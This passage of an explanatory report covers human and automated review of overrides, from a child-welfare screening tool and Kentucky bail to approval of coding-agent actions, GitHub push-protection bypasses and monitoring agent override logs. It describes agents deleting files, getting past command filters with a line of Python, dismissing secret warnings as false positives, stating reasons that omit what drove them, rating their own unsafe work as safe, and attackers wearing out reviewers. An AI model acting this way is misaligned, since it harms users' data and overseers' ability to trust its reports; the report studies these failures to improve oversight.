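Another result no longer held after the correction. The original paper found the software alone 4.5 points more accurate than the staff, but the corrected analysis found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now say they can't draw a clear conclusion about which is more accurate. The accuracy measure was weak in any case, because investigating a family affects whether the child enters foster care or the hotline gets another call.

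Among the highest-risk referrals, the racial gap in investigations fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points after the tool arrived, according to an analysis that the county cites, by Katherine Rittenhouse and two researchers who helped develop the tool. For the highest scores, this points away from the conclusion that overrides make the system fairer, but it is compatible with the earlier result. A default can make staff treat families with the same score more alike, while the scores themselves are higher on average for Black children. Making overrides harder could then narrow the racial gap among families with the same score but widen the gap that comes from differences in scores.

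Neither study shows what the approval requirement contributed. In the corrected data, the mandatory label applied to fewer than half of the children whom the software alone would have selected for investigation. For the rest, supervisors could disagree with the score without writing a justification. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions improved, because an investigation can frighten a family that doesn't need it or bring help to one that does.

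### Trials that measured harm to children

The strongest evidence that such a tool can protect children comes from a randomized trial of 4,681 referrals in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) gave staff an algorithm's assessment for only some of the referrals. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29 percent lower where staff had access to the tool. Hospital admissions are a much better outcome measure than foster care or further reports, because the agency doesn't decide who goes to hospital. Access to the tool also reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children.

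The trial tested the effect of showing staff the algorithm's assessment. It didn't compare overrides that needed approval with those that didn't, so the 29 percent reduction isn't evidence for supervisor sign-off. If anything, the result shows that a tool can help when people are free to disagree with it.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a second trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a risk score with the usual records arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest risk. Little changed for lower-risk cases. Reports of further maltreatment fell. As in the first trial, the researchers varied whether supervisors saw the score, not what they had to do to disagree with it.

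Allegheny County has no comparable result for injuries. In 2024, the county still listed evaluating the tool's effect on child safety as a future task.

### Kentucky judges who had to give a reason

Kentucky has assessed defendants' risk before trial since 1976, but judges could ignore the scores until the state passed House Bill 463 in 2011. The law required judges to consider the score when setting bail. It also made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk (Albright 2019, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*). Judges could still require money bail for these defendants but had to give a reason.

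Judges departed from the default most of the time. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the reform, found that the median judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. According to a 2018 summary by the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation, the share of these defendants who got out before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had always followed the default, it would have risen to 100 percent.

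The law had a larger effect at first. In the months after it took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). This was more than the four-point increase partly because many defendants who have to post bail can pay it and go home anyway. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the improvement had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

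Kentucky's judges drifted back towards money bail while the requirement was still in place, whereas doctors in the antibiotic trial went back to prescribing after the researchers switched off the prompts. One likely reason is that a stock phrase is enough to justify money bail, and judges who set bail every day soon learn which phrases are accepted. Judges also have an incentive to override, because people may blame them if a released defendant commits a serious crime, but hardly anyone notices when they jail someone who would have come back to court.

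The default may have partly protected judges from that blame. In later work, described in a 2025 Minneapolis Fed article, Albright examines whether a recommendation changes the consequences decision-makers face for a mistake, as well as their predictions. A judge who releases a defendant in line with the official default can point to it if things go wrong. Since Kentucky had risk scores long before 2011, the early rise in releases is easier to explain by this protection than by new information. But some judges may not have looked at the scores until the law required it.

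Albright also found that judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white defendants. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* reports no visible gap of this kind before the law. Part of the gap arose because judges in counties with more white residents followed the default more often. If one judge in a mostly white county always follows the default and another in a mostly Black county never does, Black defendants face more overrides overall, even though each judge treats all defendants alike. But Albright found racial differences within individual judges' decisions as well.

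A supervisor reading one stated reason at a time would probably miss this pattern, because each reason could sound sensible. To find it, someone would have to compare overrides for defendants with similar scores across judges and counties. That is a good argument for reviewing the whole log retrospectively, along with the cases in which judges followed the default.

Stevenson's and Albright's results don't separate the effect of requiring a reason from the effects of the new default and the duty to consider the score, because all three took effect together. The release figures end in early 2016, so they don't show how often Kentucky's judges depart from the default in 2026.

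### Does approval protect good overrides or discourage them?

In Allegheny, requiring a supervisor's approval may protect sound corrections. A screener who thinks the score is wrong can put the case to a supervisor, and doesn't carry the responsibility alone if the child later comes to harm. The higher override rate for mistaken labels is consistent with this, but the staff's knowledge of the families is enough to explain it, since they also corrected scores that were too low, where they needed no special approval.

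The pessimistic reading is that the extra work and exposure lead screeners to follow the tool even when they disagree with it. Interviews partly support this. According to the county's 2024 summary, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. The override log can't show how common this is because it omits overrides that screeners considered but did not pursue.

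Supervisors rejected about a third of the labels or more, so the approval requirement didn't deter nearly all overrides. It may still have deterred some. If supervisors would have rejected half of the labels without the requirement, it prevented many overrides, and nobody knows whether those would have been careless.

The county could find out more from its own records. Families just below and just above the cut-off for the mandatory label have nearly identical estimated risk, but only those above it get the label, and overriding it requires a written reason. A sudden jump in investigations at the cut-off would measure the combined effect of the label and the written reason. To isolate the effect of the written reason, the county would have to keep the label on every high-scoring call and waive the reason for a random half of them. Either way, it should compare what happened to the children,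 because a jump in investigations could mean better protection or unnecessary visits.

In 2024 the county planned to give screeners individual feedback on when their overrides improved or weakened decisions. This feedback would be closer than the approval rule to the kind of review studied in hospitals and trucking. As of 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as still in use but gives no thresholds, override rates or results from the feedback.

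## Asking people to approve what coding agents do

At the Allegheny hotline, a supervisor approves decisions to go against the software. People using coding agents instead approve what the software is about to do, and they may get hundreds of requests in a session. The evidence so far suggests that many people approve these requests without reading them closely.

### How an agent asks for permission

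A coding agent is software that writes and runs code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how such agents work. A language model plans a step, takes an action, observes the result and repeats. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions such as editing a file. The harness can also stop at an approval checkpoint and wait for a person.

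Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the safeguards in six widely used coding agents. Most of the harnesses check each command against a list of patterns, and a match can allow the command, block it or send the user a request for approval. These requests resemble sign-off, because the agent can't go ahead until somebody else agrees. But the person who agrees is usually the one who gave the agent the task and wants it finished.

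The reviewer can only stop actions that the harness flags, and its filters miss a lot because they check the text of a command rather than its effect on the user's files. If a filter blocks the usual command for deleting a file, the agent can still delete the file with a line of Python. A flagged command can also look routine and still be dangerous. A user who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, is approving whatever code that file contains.

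### Bypassing a security check on GitHub

Code-hosting services, where programmers store and share their work, have a more formal system. GitHub, the best known, offers a check called push protection, which blocks an upload if it finds passwords, access keys or other "secrets" in the code. By default, according to GitHub, anyone allowed to change the project's code can bypass the block by giving a reason, so it is a soft alert. GitHub then records the bypass in an audit log, creates a security alert and sends an email.

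The reason a contributor gives determines whether the alert stays open. GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations* lists three options. GitHub marks the alert as closed if the contributor chooses "It's used in tests" or "It's a false positive", and leaves it open if they choose "I'll fix it later". A contributor who uploads a working password and calls it a false positive therefore leaves no open alert.

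An organisation can instead require a reviewer's consent. GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection* explains that the contributor must then submit a request, which the reviewers have seven days to approve or deny. GitHub shows the reviewers who tried to upload the code, when, and which file contains the secret. It also records who reviewed the request in the audit log, according to its *Push protection bypass request details are included in the REST API* (2024). At Defra, the British government's environment department, contributors must also post a message with a link to the request and a brief explanation.

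Sign-off suits passwords in code better than hospital emergencies or trading desks, because the password stays out of the shared code while the reviewer decides. A contributor who can't wait can usually remove it and upload the rest.

GitHub said in *Secret scanning's delegated bypass controls for push protection (public beta)* that it wanted to reduce bypass rates in organisations where many working secrets were getting through, but there appear to be no published figures on whether the review requirement did so. As with drug alerts, a lower bypass rate alone would not show success. Organisations can also let a program approve requests automatically, so an approval in the log doesn't always mean that a person reviewed the request.

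The same approval rules can cover engineers and agents. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can upload code only to a separate branch of the project, apart from the main version. GitHub says the agent must pass the same required checks as everyone else and can't approve or merge its own work. If a project requires approvals, the person who asked the agent for the change can't supply one, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Otherwise an engineer could have an agent write the code and then approve it alone, which would defeat a rule meant to bring in a second person.

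### How closely people read the requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of approval requests. The figure had risen to 97 percent in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests they pay more attention to some decisions than to others. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so this comparison doesn't show whether they notice danger.

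Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. (Approving it was harmless, because only the text on the screen had changed.)

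The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for each test at random, so the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Engineers might be more careful with their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

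Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with its "auto mode", in which a second language model, rather than the user, approves or blocks risky actions. That model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The company had an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team customers.

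Its comparison of real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and the safety system may have flagged different kinds of sessions in each. The percentages also don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions.

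Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier article. Auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted in employees' sessions. The company wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. These users may still monitor what the agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the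 agent more often.

### What 290 reports of file problems show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most were bug reports on GitHub. The researchers classed 158 as confirmed harm, such as an erased drive. They classed 49 as demonstrations of a way to attack the user through the agent, and 83 as descriptions of a weakness without demonstrated harm.

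The researchers identified user review as one of the causes in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically, for instance by switching on what users call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, the approval request did not include enough information for the user to judge the action. A few reports fall into both groups.

In most of the 105 cases, then, the problem was that nobody was reading the requests, not that a tired person misread one. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, because users who leave the requests on must answer hundreds per session. That is plausible, although some users may have switched them off on the first day to save time. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

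The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people post when something goes wrong, and a user who reads a request and refuses it has little reason to tell anyone. Nobody counted the times approval prevented harm, so the 105 reports can't be compared with that number. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and checked its output, but some labels may still be wrong.

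### What a simulated reviewer adds

If people get worse at reviewing with each request, asking them to review more actions could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a set of 125 actions a coding agent might take. Turan deliberately included many difficult cases, such as a command that looks alarming but deletes only files the agent can easily download again. He labelled the actions himself, marking 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

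Turan then had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the agreement scale for more than two reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. This suggests that many actions have no single correct label, but all three reviewers were a language model given different instructions, and real engineers might agree more or less than they did.

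The findings about fatigue come from a simulation with no human participants. Turan assumed that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of requests and then gets steadily worse. If that number is 25, for example, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20 percent at the 65th.

| Requests before the reviewer starts to tire | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
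|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, sending every action for review is less safe than sending only some. Turan acknowledges that this follows from his assumption about fatigue. The size of the effect depends on details of the simulation, some of which are unrealistic. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, even after a break. By Turan's labels, two thirds of the 125 actions needed a person's approval or should have been blocked, far more than in ordinary work.

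Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action among many harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. When the check sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it sent 26 percent, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. A tired reviewer could therefore be a security weakness as well as a source of accidents, but how quickly real reviewers would tire is unknown.

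### Fewer requests, read more carefully

An example with invented numbers shows when reviewing less could be safer. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, and four of them are harmful. The company can have a person approve the 20 actions that an automated check considers riskiest, or approve all 200:

| Policy (invented numbers) | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that get through |
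|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the riskiest | 20 | 3 | 90% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Review everything | 200 | 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Reviewing 20 actions stops more harm than reviewing all 200, even though one harmful action never reaches the reviewer. If the check found only two of the four harmful actions, selective review would stop 1.8 on average, slightly fewer than the 2 stopped by reviewing everything. Reviewing everything would also do at least as well as selective review if the reviewer of all 200 caught at least 67.5 percent of the harmful actions instead of half.

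The results are much worse with catch rates like those of Anthropic's testers. If the reviewer catches 17 percent of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that, selective review would stop about 0.5 harmful actions a day, and reviewing everything would stop about 0.3. Selective review is still better, but neither policy offers much protection.

A good automated check could shorten the list further. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and 83 percent of the 52 dangerous ones. At those rates, a person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about four of the 200, about three of them harmful. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the 52 came from cases that somebody had already noticed. In practice, auto mode mostly sends a blocked action back to the agent to find another way, and prompts the user after three blocks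 in a row or 20 in a session.

Companies seem to be moving in this direction. According to Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft has argued that a person should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions, and the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both called approval fatigue a central weakness of requiring approval for every action. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user to confirm before it takes actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

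Another option is to let the agent work first and show the user the result before it becomes permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes, but the tests don't show whether a busy user would notice the damage.

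### Senior sign-off at Amazon

Some companies ask for approval later, when finished code is about to go into use. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out or see prices, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", which doesn't establish whether an AI tool contributed.

Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, then asked staff to attend a weekly engineering meeting that is normally optional. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026) says Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted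 change.

In public, Amazon was milder, calling the review of the website's availability "part of normal business". After earlier reports that AI tools had contributed to two failures at its cloud-computing business in December 2025, Amazon said the failures were "user error, not AI error", according to Tessl, a software company. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that Amazon also described them as "extremely limited", with one affecting a single service in parts of mainland China.

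These accounts may be compatible, since an engineer can make a mistake by giving an AI tool more access than it needs. But they suggest different remedies. If excessive access caused the failures, limiting what the tools can do would address the cause more directly than having a senior engineer read the code.

The rule could also create a lot of reading. PC Gamer notes that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a senior engineer signs off for six colleagues who each make three AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, the reviews would take four and a half hours a day. An engineer with other work would probably start skimming, and the record would still show a signature for every change. Coding agents also increase the number of changes to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode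 complete about 25 percent more code changes.

A senior engineer who reads a junior colleague's summary of a change before reading the code may simply agree with it, just as a nurse may agree with a colleague's answer heard before checking a drug. The engineer is more likely to find a serious fault by reading the code itself and asking what would happen if it failed.

Amazon doesn't appear to have published any results. A drop in failures after such a bad period would be weak evidence that sign-off worked. The rule may also slow engineers down, and fewer changes would mean fewer failures even if the reviewers caught nothing. A fair comparison between teams with and without the rule would therefore measure failures per 1,000 changes and how long urgent repairs had to wait.

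### Testing a reviewer with known errors

Real accidents are rare, so counting them is a slow way to judge a reviewer. A company can find out sooner by inserting requests it knows are bad and counting how many the reviewer refuses. Anthropic did this once with each of its hired testers, and a company could do it continuously with its own staff.

The planted requests must be safe to approve. For a command, the company can change only the text that the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did. For a finished code change, it can insert a fault and have the system automatically withdraw the change once the reviewer has decided. The requests should arrive at random times and look like ordinary ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

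A reviewer who refuses everything would catch every bad request, so the company also has to count how often the reviewer refuses safe ones. These refusals matter when work can't wait. A reviewer who catches nine of ten bad requests but also blocks a third of the safe ones may lead colleagues to turn off the approval step.

Judging one reviewer takes a fair number of planted requests. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 percent. If they catch 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 82 to 95 percent. At one planted request a day, 100 would take several months, so most companies would have to combine the results of a whole team.

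More frequent tests would give results sooner but would also change what they measure. If 1 in 50 real requests is harmful and the company plants another in every 50, the reviewer sees twice as many bad requests as before and may become more alert. The extra alertness is good for safety while the tests continue, but the score may overstate how well the reviewer would do without them.

The score also depends on which bad requests a company plants. They need to be ones that any expert would refuse, because otherwise a "miss" may just be a difference of opinion. But clear cases are also the easiest to catch. Most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command, and they would probably have done no better with subtle ones. A company could add harder examples from its own past accidents, where it knows the action caused damage.

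Random timing would also let the company measure how a reviewer's performance changes over a session instead of relying on the curve Turan assumed. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the planted requests among the first 30 they review and 50 percent after that, the company could limit each session to 30 requests or send fewer harmless actions for review. If they miss most of the planted requests from the start, shorter sessions won't help much, and the company should first check whether the requests show what the action will do, such as which files it will delete, and whether the reviewers know enough to recognise the danger.

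## Reviewing the overrides that software agents log

Some people who use coding agents stop approving each action, so the agent handles warnings alone. For example, an agent permitted to bypass GitHub's check for passwords can enter "It's a false positive" and continue, which leaves a log entry much like the one a physician leaves when overriding an alert. There appears to be no published trial of reviewing such entries, so the case for reviewing them rests on reasoning and related experiments.

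### Who is left to deter

Doctors in the antibiotic trial had reputations to protect. An agent has no career to lose and often keeps no memory between tasks, in which case a reprimand after one task can't affect the next. An operator could add a line to the agent's instructions saying that someone reviews every override. That might reduce overrides, because language models respond to their instructions, but it would work just as well if nobody read the log. A company could easily measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without the line.

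Review can still deter the people who wrote the agent's instructions and decided which warnings it may dismiss, and the developer who trained the model. Reviewers can hold them to account only if the log records who set up the agent and which versions of the model and instructions it was using.

Operators can also distort the results more easily than physicians can. A physician can stay out of the log only by giving up sound orders one by one, while an operator whose manager counts overrides can tell every agent to obey all warnings, or can switch the warnings off. Either change takes a few minutes and reduces the number of logged overrides, whether or not the agents' work has become safer.

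### Feedback that reaches every copy

Telling an agent that it was wrong has no lasting effect unless the feedback changes its instructions, its permissions or the model's training.

Instructions are the quickest to change, but agents don't always follow them. Language models are also sensitive to small changes in wording, as Reid and colleagues point out, so a new instruction may alter behaviour in unrelated tasks. Changing permissions is more dependable. If the operator removes the agent's ability to dismiss a warning, the soft alert becomes a hard stop, but this also blocks sound overrides. Training could improve the agent's judgement more broadly, but it takes longer, and usually only the developer can do it.

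A correction reaches every copy of the agent that shares the changed instructions, permissions or training. An operator can therefore correct 500 copies with one edit, whereas the pharmacists in Leuven had to persuade physicians one at a time. A reviewer's mistake also reaches every copy, which is a serious risk because expert reviewers in the hospital studies often reached different verdicts on similar overrides.

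A company that has saved an agent's files and instructions can also test a correction by rerunning the agent from the moment of the warning, perhaps 20 times with the old instructions and 20 times with the new ones. Hospitals have no equivalent test, because a physician can't see the same patient again with no memory of the first decision. The company should rerun justified overrides as well as wrong ones, to check whether the correction has made the agent too likely to comply with warnings. The results are only as reliable as the reconstruction of the original situation, and the company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

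An organisation can correct only the agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish these from agents that several organisations run on a shared platform and from agents that meet on the open internet. If a supplier's agent dismissed the warning, a reviewer can complain to the supplier or block the agent, but can't edit its instructions.

### Fuller logs, doubtful reasons

Agents' override logs should be more useful than people's for repairing alerts. The harness can store every command and its result, the files the agent read and the full text of the warning. Unlike the physicians in Riyadh, an agent can also write a complete explanation every time. Maintainers can often check the outcome of an override too. Reid and colleagues note that programs can verify the results of software work and that errors there surface quickly, whereas a qualified person must assess legal work.

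In Boston, angry comments led the hospitals to broken alerts. Reviewers may lose that clue with software agents, because an agent may write a calm, plausible reason whether or not the alert is broken.

The stated reason may also leave out what led to the override. Suppose an agent's instructions stress that it must finish by noon, and because of this deadline it dismisses a password warning, but it logs only "test file" as the reason. A reviewer who believed that reason would adjust the rule for test files and leave the deadline instruction unchanged.

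Researchers study such omissions by planting hints in questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out intermediate "thinking" before they answer. The models answered each question without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer or apparent information about the grading. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model had acknowledged the hint's influence.

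The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases, depending on the model. Young cites earlier results of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied by type of hint, averaging only 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency.

These percentages are rough. Young reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, Cohen's kappa between methods was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to dismiss.

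Which text the log stores also matters. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 cases from the same data and found that the thinking and the answer diverged in 55.4 percent. The rate was 92.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best overall score in Young's study. A company that logged only this model's final explanations could lose the most informative part of the record.

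A low divergence rate isn't necessarily good. Seed-1.6-Flash had the worst score in Young's study but diverged in only 32.6 percent of cases, presumably because it often didn't mention the hint in either text.

These percentages come from exam questions with planted hints, so they don't show how often agents misstate their reasons for overrides during real tasks. They do show that a reviewer shouldn't treat an agent's stated reason as the established cause of an override. The same was true of the reasons physicians typed in Leuven.

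A reviewer can check some things about an override from the log alone. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) separately tests whether poker-playing agents carry out the decision they state and whether that decision follows from their own reasoning. For an override log, software could often do the first check by comparing the stated decision with the recorded command, but the second requires someone to follow the agent's reasoning.

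Neither check would uncover the unmentioned deadline. To test whether it mattered, the company could delete it from the instructions and rerun the task several times. If the agent then stops dismissing the warning, the deadline probably contributed. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method for finding the events and sentences in an agent's history that drove an action, even when the task didn't fail. They report that it reliably identifies the pivotal ones. If it also works on overrides, maintainers could use it to choose which parts of the history to remove first.

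### Ten thousand overrides a day

Interception is the hardest route for a human reviewer because an agent can dismiss a warning and act within seconds. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks of systems with many agents. The reviewer will usually be too late unless the system holds the action for approval or can undo it afterwards.

Volume is also a problem. Suppose a company's agents override 10,000 warnings a day. At two minutes each, reading them all would take 333 hours, or a full working day for about 42 people. Two minutes is optimistic if the reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent was doing.

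The company could read a random sample instead. The table shows how likely a sample is to include at least one example of a fault present in 0.1 percent of overrides, and how likely it is to include one particular grave override:

| What people read (invented numbers) | Reading time | Chance of including the 0.1% fault | Chance of including the single grave override |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 overrides from one day | 333 hours | 100% | 100% |
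| A random 100 from one day | 3.3 hours | 10% | 1% |
| A random 3,000 from one day | 100 hours | 97% | 30% |
| A random 3,000 from 30 days | 100 hours | 95% | 1% |

The 95 percent figure comes from multiplying small chances. Each override in the sample has a 99.9 percent chance of not showing the fault, and 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. That leaves a 95 percent chance of at least one example. (The figure is slightly higher for a single day because 3,000 is a large share of that day's log.)

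Reviewers may miss a fault even when the monthly sample includes an example of it. If they recognise the fault only half the time, their chance of finding it in the sample falls from 95 to about 78 percent.

As in the hospital example, random sampling is therefore more useful for finding problems to fix than for catching individual harmful overrides. To catch a single disastrous override, the company needs a rule that selects the most dangerous actions, such as deleting data or sending money. If the rule selects 50 of the day's overrides, one person can read them all in 100 minutes. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would help show whether the rule misses anything important.

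An agent stuck in a loop might also log hundreds of nearly identical overrides, which would crowd out the other entries in a random sample. Grouping entries by task and alert before sampling would reduce this problem. As with physicians, the reviewer should also see some warnings that agents obeyed.

### A second model as the reviewer

A language model could read all 10,000 entries fast enough to hold back some of the actions. The cheapest option is to ask the agent to review its own override in the same conversation, but this is also one of the least reliable.

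In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk, showing the actions either in a new conversation or as something the model had just produced. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output.

In one test, models judged whether code changes were correct, and researchers checked those judgments by running the software's tests. A model rating changes in a new conversation had a 99 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen working change above a faulty one. That chance fell to 92 percent when the model rated its own change in a follow-up message, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the change in one reply. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe change when they reviewed their own work.

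A company can avoid most of the bias simply by sending each override to a new conversation for review, because the bias depends mostly on where the action appears. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code changed its ratings very little. Letting the model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is uncertain.

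Their results also complicate the use of known errors to test reviewers. The bias was weak or absent in many tests where models rated actions that another model or a person had produced. A company that tests self-review on a fixed set of examples could therefore get an excellent score from a poor reviewer. It should test the agent on errors the agent has made itself.

Models can differ greatly in how well they find their own errors. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models convert programs from Python 2 to Python 3, which handles some divisions differently, and then check whether their converted programs still behaved the same way. Overall, the models caught about 68 percent of the unintended changes, but one model caught none of its own, while the model that made the most caught all of its own. Several models correctly explained how the two versions differ but still reported that the program's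 behaviour had not changed. A polished explanation is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer's verdict is right.

A different model might catch wrong overrides that the first one misses, provided the two make different mistakes. Suppose 100 overrides are wrong and each model misses 20 of them. About four will get past both models if their misses are unrelated, but all 20 will if they miss the same ones.

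Real models fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing among three wrong answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by another kind of automated judge.

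The results are similar for forecasting, a very different task, but the comparison with people is less convincing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but these come from earlier research. Surprising events also make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so part of the 0.77 may reflect the questions rather than a shared way of thinking.

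*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test of a second reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Models then reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten conditions. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors (about 64), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent (about 85).

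The extra 21 errors may not be due to diversity. GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer, since the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better alone than Claude reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 43 percent of the errors.

Song excluded one set of Claude's self-reviews because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and could not verify the remaining Claude reviews against raw output. The errors were also planted, so they may not be the kind that Claude would naturally make or overlook. This may explain why Claude did hardly any better in a new conversation than in the original one, since Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged their own output.

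*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection of code, but concedes that a model reviewing code may share blind spots with the model that wrote it. It recommends requiring several reviewers, potentially based on different models, to all agree before a change goes ahead. It also notes that a model may simply approve a change when an unsure person would usually express doubt.

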